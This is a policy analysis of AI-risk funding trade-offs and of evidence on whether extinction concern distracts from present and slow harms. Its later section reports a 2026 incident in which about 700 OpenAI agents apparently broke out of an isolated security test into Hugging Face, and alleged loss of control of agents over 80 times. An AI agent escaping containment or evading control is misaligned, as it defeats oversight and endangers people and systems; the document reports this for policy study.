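Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on what the money buys. Refunding fraud victims has nearly constant returns, because the thousandth refund helps about as much as the first. Returns on research usually diminish. The official's share of total spending matters too. The fourth row shows that money from others can reverse the order, so that the problem with the greatest weight gets the least. If others were already spending billions on all three problems, $100 million would hardly change the return on any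 of them, and the official would do best to put it all into whichever offered the highest return. That is one reason Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors may sensibly concentrate on one area.

### Why averaging is disputed

The averages are less neutral than they look because each outlook's weights were set to add up to 1, which treats the two as having equally much at stake. A strong longtermist would object that far more is at stake under the first outlook, and the last row shows the effect of accepting that objection. If the first outlook's stakes counted a thousand times as much, the split would be almost exactly 90, 5 and 5, and the second outlook would have almost no effect on it.

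Beckstead and Thomas proved more generally that someone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility across theories, and gives any credence to a theory on which reckless gambles are worth taking, must become reckless too. Making every outlook's weights add up to 1 keeps that theory from dominating the decision, but only by assuming that the outlooks have equal stakes, which is false under that theory.

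An official can avoid comparing stakes across the two outlooks by dividing the money equally between them and spending $50 million according to each. With logarithmic returns, if each half is allocated without regard to the other, the combined allocations are again 55, 27.5 and 17.5. With constant returns, one half goes entirely to catastrophe and the other entirely to present harm. Slow harm gets nothing because neither outlook ranks it first, although the second gives it considerable weight. An official who uses this method should check whether any problem has lost out only because it came second under every outlook.

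Coefficient Giving admits it has no precise formula for balancing outlooks, so whichever method the official prefers, the split of $55 million, $27.5 million and $17.5 million is best treated as a starting point for argument. The proposals may not come in those sizes either. If $17.5 million is too little for a ten-year panel on trust, it is better to fund a smaller study properly than to start the large one and abandon it.

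### Measures that serve several aims

Some spending helps with more than one kind of harm, which makes the exact split less important. Incident reporting is the cheapest example. A system that collects cases of fraud and wrongful decisions can also collect near misses, such as an AI agent that got out of its test environment, though it does little about slowly building harms. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for incident reporting.

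Independent testers can check the same model for discrimination and for dangerous capabilities, although a laboratory that is good at one may lack the skills for the other. Liability works best for present harm. A court can order a company to compensate a pensioner, but a million deaths, valued at the US Department of Transportation's figure of $11.8 million each, would come to $11.8 trillion, more than any company could pay. It may also be impossible to prove who caused a slowly building harm. Mengesha suggests collecting some of the money in advance. Companies and agencies would file plans stating how they will respond to given warning signs, and could post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act.

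Institutional resilience helps against the widest range of harms. Hospitals with spare capacity help in any pandemic, however it started, and courts that work quickly help both the wrongly accused and a society under slow strain. Mengesha accepts that preventing existential risk still has the highest expected value overall, but argues that most existing effort already goes into prevention, so an extra dollar may do more for coordination and recovery. Prevention can also fail over many attempts. If safeguards stop 99% of dangerous attempts, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%. The argument for resilience is weaker for an AI takeover, which may leave no functioning institutions to recover with.

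In other cases the aims conflict. Monitoring everybody's messages and laboratory orders might stop somebody from designing a virus, but surveillance is one of the slow harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Restricting the most powerful models to a few vetted companies makes misuse harder but also concentrates power in those companies. Publishing a model so that anyone can inspect it for bias also lets criminals remove its safeguards. Even efforts to prevent fraud can do harm, as they did to the wrongly accused Dutch families. An official who funds such a measure should subtract the harm it does from its benefit, measuring both in the same units.

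### Signs of a bad allocation

The clearest sign that an allocation is unreliable is that it depends entirely on one untested number. The official can check for this by varying each input across its plausible range and seeing whether the allocation changes. In the example with constant returns, all $100 million goes to preventing catastrophe if the official's credence in the first outlook is above about 26%, and to reducing present harm if it is below. Nobody can defend the difference between a credence of 27% and one of 25%, so an allocation that depends on it is arbitrary. With logarithmic returns, lowering the credence from 27% to 25% moves only $1.4 million away from preventing catastrophe.

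A second sign is a zero that nobody measured. If the university's box is blank and a spreadsheet reads the blank as zero, slow harm loses its whole $17.5 million, even though nobody decided to cut it. Its weight was 0.05 under one outlook and 0.30 under the other, so an accurate entry would give a range of $5 million to $30 million and the cost of narrowing it.

Implausibly large ratios deserve suspicion too. 80,000 Hours's scores sometimes made one problem look 10,000 times as good an investment as another, and the organization does not believe differences that large, because a very high score may contain a mistake. Finally, an allocation is suspect if no finding could change it. Before the money goes out, the official should be able to name a result that would move some of next year's budget from one proposal to another, such as a failed pandemic exercise or a steady level of trust after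 five years of heavy AI use.

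## Checking whether concern about extinction takes attention from present harms

An official who spends $55 million of a $100 million budget on preventing catastrophe has $45 million left for everything else. The distraction claim is that concern about extinction also reduces what society as a whole does about present harms. If the claim is true, the official should count that loss against every public warning about extinction.

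The claim that concern about extinction takes attention from present harms can be about public worry, news coverage, research money, talent or legislation. Each of these can change without the others, so a result about one does not settle the rest. For example, voters may worry about deepfakes as much as ever while their parliament spends its limited time on superintelligence instead.

It also matters whether the total grows. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends ten days a year on AI, all of them on present harms. Then it becomes interested in extinction and gives that subject 40% of its AI days. If it still has only ten, present harms fall to six. If the new interest leads it to hold twenty, present harms get twelve, which is more than before. When extinction takes a share *e* of the total, present harms lose time only if the total grows by less than a factor of

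1 / (1 − *e*)

At 40% that factor is about 1.67, so the committee would need about 17 days instead of ten.

### The case for distraction

The ethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) made the fullest academic case that concern about extinction takes attention from present harms, in *AI and the falling sky*. They argued that extinction makes a good headline, so people repeat the warnings and give them more weight than the evidence supports, and immediate threats get less attention. Many of the warnings come from tech leaders, who profit from AI and so have a conflict of interest when they lead the ethical debate. Others come from longtermists, whom Jecker and colleagues consider too narrow a group to represent all of humanity.

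Their list of neglected subjects includes biased medical advice, invented facts, misinformation and lost privacy. It also includes existential risks that don't come from AI, such as nuclear war, and benefits of AI, such as new antibiotics. They proposed a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside all of these. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a press release about the article, also blames reporters who invite warnings about extinction.

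Jecker and colleagues showed that the warnings are prominent and that the present harms are real, but they did not measure whether attention to those harms fell. One poll they cited suggests it did not. In 2023, when extinction was often in the news, *Nature* asked 1,600 scientists about AI in research. Of these, 69% said it could lead people to rely on patterns without understanding them, and 58% said it could entrench bias. The poll was about AI in science, so respondents were unlikely to focus on extinction, but they were still worried about ordinary problems despite the headlines.

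Politicians and editors have also claimed that concern about extinction takes attention from present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. A *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, objects that such critics want to push the question of extinction aside.

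### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether concern about extinction makes the public worry less about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments from 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

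Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate problems, and a third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

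Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing a problem, "likelihood" meant the chance that the problem would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column adjusts for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

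| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| Capability, immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
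| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. Six of the seven estimates of the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate risks are positive, whereas distraction should have lowered those ratings. In the June experiment, every group considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones and about equally serious if they happened.

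The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which the distraction claim predicts. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, barely above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it would be wrong to ignore it. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's but not a small one.

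In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments support this careful conclusion well. They are good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for present harms.

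### From five headlines to a public agenda

Newspapers have limited space, which the experiments did not account for. Hoes and Gilardi gave one group extinction headlines and the control group none, so they measured the effect of reading more about AI. On a front page, an extinction story may replace one about wrongful benefit decisions, and readers who never see the second story cannot become worried by it.

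The ratings did not force a choice either. A participant could give every risk a ten, whereas a finance minister has to divide a limited budget. Many people in the control group had also probably heard about extinction already, since the experiments began eight months after the *Statement on AI Risk*, so the results show the effect of slightly more exposure, not of years of it. The participants were also ordinary adults, whereas editors, legislators and grant-makers decide much of what a society does. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether it affects agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

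Researchers can also study longer exposure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk and then joined a discussion. Before and after the event, attendees answered questions about how large they thought the existential risk from AI was, how confident they were, and how high a priority reducing it should be. Adding questions about fraud and discrimination to a similar survey would make it a harder test of distraction than five headlines, although people who choose to attend such a talk may not resemble the general public.

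### What the news covered

If extinction had taken over the news, it should be prominent in a large sample of articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI that national news sites published between January 2022 and October 2024. With the help of a language model, they extracted 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. They sorted these into six categories, which ranked as follows, from most to least common:

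1. societal risks
2. risks to legal and other rights
3. unsafe content
4. cognitive risks
5. existential risks
6. environmental risks

Extinction clearly did not dominate this coverage, but it could still have displaced some other stories. A ranking for the whole period cannot show whether coverage of present harms dipped when the warnings peaked in 2023. The method also gives a front-page story no more weight than a passing mention. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so some large newspapers may be missing.

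### Companies, politicians and funders

The popular form of the claim is often about power. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it as an argument with two premises: talk of existential risk has four effects, and if it does, it distracts from present harms. They asked whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether the effect would distract anyone.

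| Supposed effect | Does it occur? | Is talk of existential risk the cause? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily |
| Tech executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly; academics and others are prominent too | More likely their existing power and money | It could |
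| Companies steer debate towards the future | Little evidence | Companies seem to prefer other tactics, such as restricting what staff may disclose | Yes, if they also played down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Not mainly | The evidence suggests not | In principle |

The analysis is useful because it separates correlation from causation. It is less convincing as a verdict, because "no evidence" of an effect may only mean that nobody has looked properly, and some of the examples are already old. For the last row, Swoboda and colleagues relied partly on decisions by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites actions by the governors of California and New York in 2025 as signs that political attention has since moved towards catastrophic risk. Uuk also works for the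 Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

Much of their evidence on attention comes from indicators that a researcher named Grunewald gathered in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. When interest in existential risk rose, Google searches for most present harms, and for the people and groups campaigning against them, did not clearly fall. Copyright was an exception, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, went up.

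The League also continued to receive funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave it $570,000 for five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 the foundation gave it $1.33 million for three years, or about $443,000 a year. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the 2023 grant may reflect priorities from before the warnings. Nobody knows how much the League would have received without the warnings.

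These indicators are now mainly of historical interest. They are evidence against the immediate collapse in support for work on present harms that some statements from 2023 seemed to predict, but they cannot rule out a gradual shift. Grunewald, who works on AI governance, was also closer to the safety camp.

### Two research fields that both grew

Data on published research cover a longer and more recent period. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract, and argues that AI safety is overshadowing AI ethics, but whether the numbers support this depends on the denominator used.

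| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Ethics as a share of all papers | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| Ethics as a share of ethics and safety combined | 90% | 49% |

Ethics fell from nine-tenths of the combined ethics and safety papers to just under half. If the two fields had shared a fixed number of places, ethics would have lost almost half its papers. But their combined share of all accepted papers grew 2.4-fold, and by the committee's arithmetic, growth of about 1.9-fold would have been enough for ethics to keep its share of all accepted papers. Safety therefore grew at the expense of other computer science, not of ethics.

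The table can't rule out that ethics would have grown even faster without safety. Its decline relative to safety may also matter. A minister who wanted one adviser on the dangers of AI would almost certainly have found someone from ethics in 2020, but by 2025 might as easily have found someone from safety. The two advisers would know different things. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's sample mention race, and none names Black communities. An agency that replaced its ethics staff with safety staff could lose most of its knowledge of racial harm, even if ethics was thriving elsewhere.

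Growth in safety research is also not the same as growth in research on extinction. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers are about how models work inside, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, fall under the categories most closely related to catastrophe: keeping control of AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk.

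The definitions also affect the totals. Silva counted almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the six years. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covers a similar set of conferences but found nearly equal numbers, 2,959 and 2,874. Its definition of safety is broader and includes work on making models robust and explainable.

Evidence on talent is more indirect. In the same *Mind the Gap!* data, 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. This makes it less likely that safety grew by recruiting established ethics researchers, but it doesn't show what new doctoral students would otherwise have studied.

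### Whether present harms mobilise more people

Some people who worry about catastrophe have considered the opposite strategy of campaigning on present harms first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They wanted to find out which would do most to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

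Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. People therefore had to choose between messages, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not require. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk ranked last.

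The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also few for judging a whole theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A ranking cannot show whether the last message had any effect, only that the others had more. Calling a message compelling is also much easier than writing to a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

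Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral observers. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation and one for Blue State, and the paper is openly about how to mobilise the public. They want strong rules on catastrophic risk and are looking for the best way to get them. That gives them a reason to favour messages that work, but no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

Earlier polling by the Seismic Foundation suggests why the subject matters less to voters than to specialists. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. About 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In various polls, about 60% also said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet respondents to the foundation's survey ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and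 unemployment. So most people can say they are concerned about each of several dangers when a pollster asks, while few treat any of them as a political priority.

This makes it harder to believe that warnings of extinction distract the public from present harms. If the warnings rarely move people to act, they are unlikely to be drawing effort away from campaigns about jobs or children. They might still influence a few ministers and donors, which a public survey would not detect.

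### Where the concerns help each other and where they compete

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to rules that also limit catastrophic ones. After reports that chatbots had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, a legislature might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later help with more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this with environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single agenda. They admit that the process could stop at a shallow measure, such as an age limit for chatbots.

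Arvind Narayanan once accepted the argument that concern about extinction distracts from present harms, but after Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he said he had been wrong. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other in policy, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. In the United States, both camps may lose more to politicians who want few rules of any kind than to each other.

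Concern about extinction competes with concern about present harms when the time or attention available for both is fixed. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers reasoned that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work, but otherwise present harms lose attention. Similarly, a legislature with one free week before an election can pass a bill on deepfakes or one on frontier models, but perhaps not both.

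A small regulator has a similar problem with staff. It may be able to hire only one more specialist, and someone who can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge may not know how to investigate a benefits office. When a grant budget is fixed, money spent on one kind of harm is unavailable for the other. The two can also need different remedies. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that removing biased and toxic material from training data might be a priority for present harms and yet, on some views of existential risk, do nothing to reduce it.

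Some advocates treat extinction and present harms as rival concerns even where they need not be. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that other issues would no longer matter once everyone was extinct. An official who reasoned like that would spend nothing on present harms, however large the budget.

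### Testing one institution

Arguments about "the debate" as a whole are hard to settle, but anyone with access to an institution's records can check that institution. The first step is to choose one limited resource, such as hearing days, staff time or grant money, and the year in which the institution began to work on extinction. Then count how much went to present harms before and after, and do the same for a similar institution that did not take up extinction. Here is an invented example for two regulators, in months of staff time:

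| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator A, present harms | 120 | 108 |
| Regulator A, extinction | 0 | 48 |
| Regulator B, present harms | 100 | 110 |
| Regulator B, extinction | 0 | 0 |

Regulator B's work on present harms grew by 10%. If Regulator A's had grown at the same rate, it would have reached 132 months, but it fell 24 months short, which is half of the 48 months A spent on extinction. On this estimate, half of the time spent on extinction came from work on present harms, and the rest came from new staff or other subjects. A shortfall near zero would mean no distraction, and a negative one would mean that interest in extinction had brought in extra help for present harms.

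The person doing the count should decide in advance how to classify work that serves both purposes, such as a general audit, and ask a colleague to classify a sample independently. Slow harms need their own row, because a regulator could protect its fraud team and drop a long-term study of public trust instead. Two regulators are too few to rule out coincidence, so a direct record of the decision would help. A memo reassigning three fraud investigators to a new frontier AI team would be strong evidence of distraction. If the three left during a hiring freeze, the shortfall has a different cause.

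## Why slow harms get less political attention

Researchers who work on slow harms often think that politicians react to sudden harms and overlook gradual ones. If these researchers are right, the official can infer little about how serious the university's subject is from politicians' indifference to it. But the official would first need to check whether politicians are in fact ignoring the subject.

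### What governments write about

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies from thirteen countries. It separated "proximate" risks, which come from existing systems, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weaker democratic accountability and advanced AI with the wrong goals. When governments discussed risks, they focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and rarely mentioned structural risks.

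Iluobe and Selvan argue that near-term risks get more attention because they have identifiable victims and fit the rules regulators already enforce. A minister who appears in a deepfake can demand a law against deepfakes. Growing dependence on foreign technology has no such victim and is hard to legislate against. They also considered the argument that countries short of hospitals and electricity could reasonably treat AI safety as a luxury, but found it incomplete because disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm and the dependence is already growing.

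The study is weaker evidence about slow harms than it first appears. The structural risks that governments neglected include both gradual concentration of power and AI that pursues its own goals, which could cause a sudden catastrophe. The study classes job losses as proximate, though they can take years to build up, and governments did notice them. Iluobe and Selvan also gave each country one overall score for safety, so readers cannot see how often each risk came up.

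In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) recorded which risks appeared in the reports of 18 US state AI committees and compared them with 65 documents, mostly from research, that classify AI risks.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
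| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Overreliance on AI | 32% | 27% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Pollution of information and loss of consensus reality | 16% | 6% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

The committees mostly wrote about familiar problems. Only one of their 18 reports mentioned loss of human agency, and only one mentioned the loss of a shared reality. But no report mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, so the committees did not neglect these slow harms in favour of an AI takeover.

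Slow harms seem to get political attention only if someone measures them and someone is responsible for them. Job losses are the clearest example of a slow harm that gets attention. Governments publish employment figures every month, labour departments have to answer for them, and voters worry about their own pay. Nobody publishes a monthly figure for human agency, and no department is responsible for it.

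The counts are only a rough guide. Migineishvili and colleagues counted any mention, however brief, and nearly all the reports date from 2023 to 2025. Industry was also heavily represented on many committees. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from companies.

### Why gradual change is hard to notice

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, a position paper from October 2026, Dawei Li, Bohan Jiang and Huan Liu of Arizona State University give three reasons why people overlook slow harms:

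- **Salience.** Anyone can copy a dangerous chatbot answer and show it to a minister. A user's growing reluctance to consider other views leaves no such record.
- **Attribution.** If a user becomes more isolated, it is hard to show that the chatbot is to blame.
- **Measurement.** A tester can score an answer in seconds, but detecting a change in people takes much longer.

They call the result *trajectory neglect*. People underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single answers and identifiable incidents. In their example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read it alone would approve it. But over many conversations, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps offering them,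 until other explanations become hard for the user to consider.

Their evidence comes mainly from social media. In one study they cite, people who won approval online for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. In another, social media use was associated with better moods in some teenagers, worse moods in others and no clear change in the rest. The evidence on chatbots is thinner. A three-week study found that flattering AI affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world company. But Li and colleagues say that the updated report of the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues found no significant effect from the type of chatbot or conversation people were assigned.

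These studies show how small effects could build up, but they do not measure political attention. Li and colleagues also argue that vivid catastrophes draw attention away from slow harms, but this fits poorly with 18 state reports that never mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. They do not treat a harm's visibility as a measure of its importance.

### Events that open a debate

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, is the classic study of focusing events. It defines these as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and politicians at about the same time. Birkland followed news coverage and congressional testimony after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress, for example, had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for about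 14 years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

Birkland found that an event matters more when organised groups are ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers had proposals ready when an earthquake struck, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes. A loss of public trust is at a disadvantage because no single event reveals it to everyone and few organisations have a bill ready to address it.

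Some slow problems produce small events along the way. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020), Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard called such a problem a *creeping crisis*, which they defined as a threat to shared values or vital systems that develops over time, gives early signs, receives varying amounts of attention, and never gets an adequate response. Officials may know about the threat for years, but the concern raised by each early sign fades before anyone has dealt with the cause.

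People also get used to gradual change. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States to see when people commented on the weather. People commented on unusual temperatures at first, but less when they recurred year after year. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather they had experienced between two and eight years earlier. Unusual temperatures still made the tone of their posts more negative after they had stopped remarking on them.

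Nobody has shown that trust in the news works the same way, but the toy model of damage and repair illustrates the danger. In the society that repairs 5% of its damage a year, damage rises by 18 units in the first five years and by 8 between years 15 and 20. Someone comparing each year with five years earlier would think the problem was easing just as the society crossed the threshold for collapse.

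### Why voters reward rescue

Even politicians who see a harm coming may gain little by preventing it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in each county with the county's results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness, such as flood defences.

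Between 1985 and 2004, the U.S. federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Spending 1% more on preparedness reduced later damage by only about 0.1%, but disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year, so that reduction was worth many times its cost. Relief rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election, while preparedness spending, excluding fire department grants mostly aimed at terrorism, fell from $1.41 to $0.53.

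Healy and Malhotra suggested several reasons. Relief often arrives as a payment to a particular family, whereas everyone shares the benefit of a flood wall. Journalists cover rescues more than drainage works. A wall may not prevent a flood until after the president who funded it has left office, and even then nobody can see the flood that would have happened without it.

This mechanism is not limited to slow harms. Of the three proposals, only the charity's resembles relief, because it helps people who have already lost their savings. The biosecurity agency and the university want money to address harms that voters may never see, and if the agency succeeds, it will have no pandemic to point to. The agency does have one political advantage, because people remember COVID-19.

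Voters may not always be indifferent to prevention. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study which found that people opposed this spending mainly because they lacked information about the advantages of preparedness over relief, not because they lacked experience of disasters. If the same is true of AI, the university could win support before a crisis by explaining what early measurement would save.

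### After the break-in at Hugging Face

The second half of 2026 offers a test of these ideas. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated cybersecurity test. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Thirteen days later, the cybersecurity committee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing (Reuters, 2026, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers.

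On 26 August, OpenAI published a report and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley's investigation became public on 10 September. He called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the same day California subpoenaed the company. California sued on 16 November, 118 days after the announcement.

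The break-in fits Birkland's definition closely, including the part about revealing greater possible harm. The direct damage was modest. The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face said that no other models, datasets or applications that customers use were affected. Senators were alarmed by what such agents might do next. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research called the recent incidents "our warning shots" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

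Advocates were ready too. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI. On the same day, the Brennan Center for Justice published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which urged Congress to look into systemic failures with regulation in mind.

The case also looks like a creeping crisis that produced a large event. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If that is right, dozens of early signs drew no public reaction, and people learned of them because one break-in led to an investigation.

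Attention to the break-in led to letters, inquiries, a hearing, lawsuits and the company's own safeguards, but it did not quickly lead to a law. The federal government had begun to act before the break-in, with a June order that asked companies to give it up to 30 days to assess their most powerful models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). When the White House announced another order and an agreement with industry on 29 September, the vice president praised cooperation with companies rather than regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The break-in may have had little to do with either order.

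In the second half of the year, around the time of the inquiries into OpenAI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their latest figures, which showed a growing shortfall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. No company could announce that shortfall or apologise for it. Hiring fewer young people breaks no law, so an attorney general had nobody to subpoena, and a senator who asked about the cause would have heard conflicting answers from economists.

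This is only one pair of cases, and the two differ in more than speed. OpenAI was a single, famous company that had admitted what happened, and it may have broken the law. A slow harm with an equally clear culprit might also have led to lawsuits, as social media eventually did. The California Attorney General's office links heavy use by young people to depression and anxiety, and accuses Meta and TikTok in court of designing their platforms to be addictive. In 2021, a leak of internal research by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, connected this slow harm to a specific event, written evidence and a company that could be sued. California and other states sued Meta in October 2023, two years after the leak and 19 years after Facebook's launch.

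An event can also draw attention to a slowly building weakness that has little to do with the event's immediate cause. The Senate rarely holds hearings on underfunded water companies, but at the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told senators that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

### Seventy-one years of leaded petrol

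A focusing event can also direct attention to the wrong part of a problem, as happened with leaded petrol. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that made the lead additive. According to William Kovarik's *Ethyl-Leaded Gasoline* (2005), newspapers covered the deaths, several cities and states banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales. In May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference.

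Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, worried more about the public than about the factory. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everybody would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. In January 1926 an expert committee reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban. It had only about seven months to investigate, and it compared garage workers and drivers exposed to the fuel with others who were not. It recommended further research because longer exposure might still do harm, but the government did not follow this up, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research.

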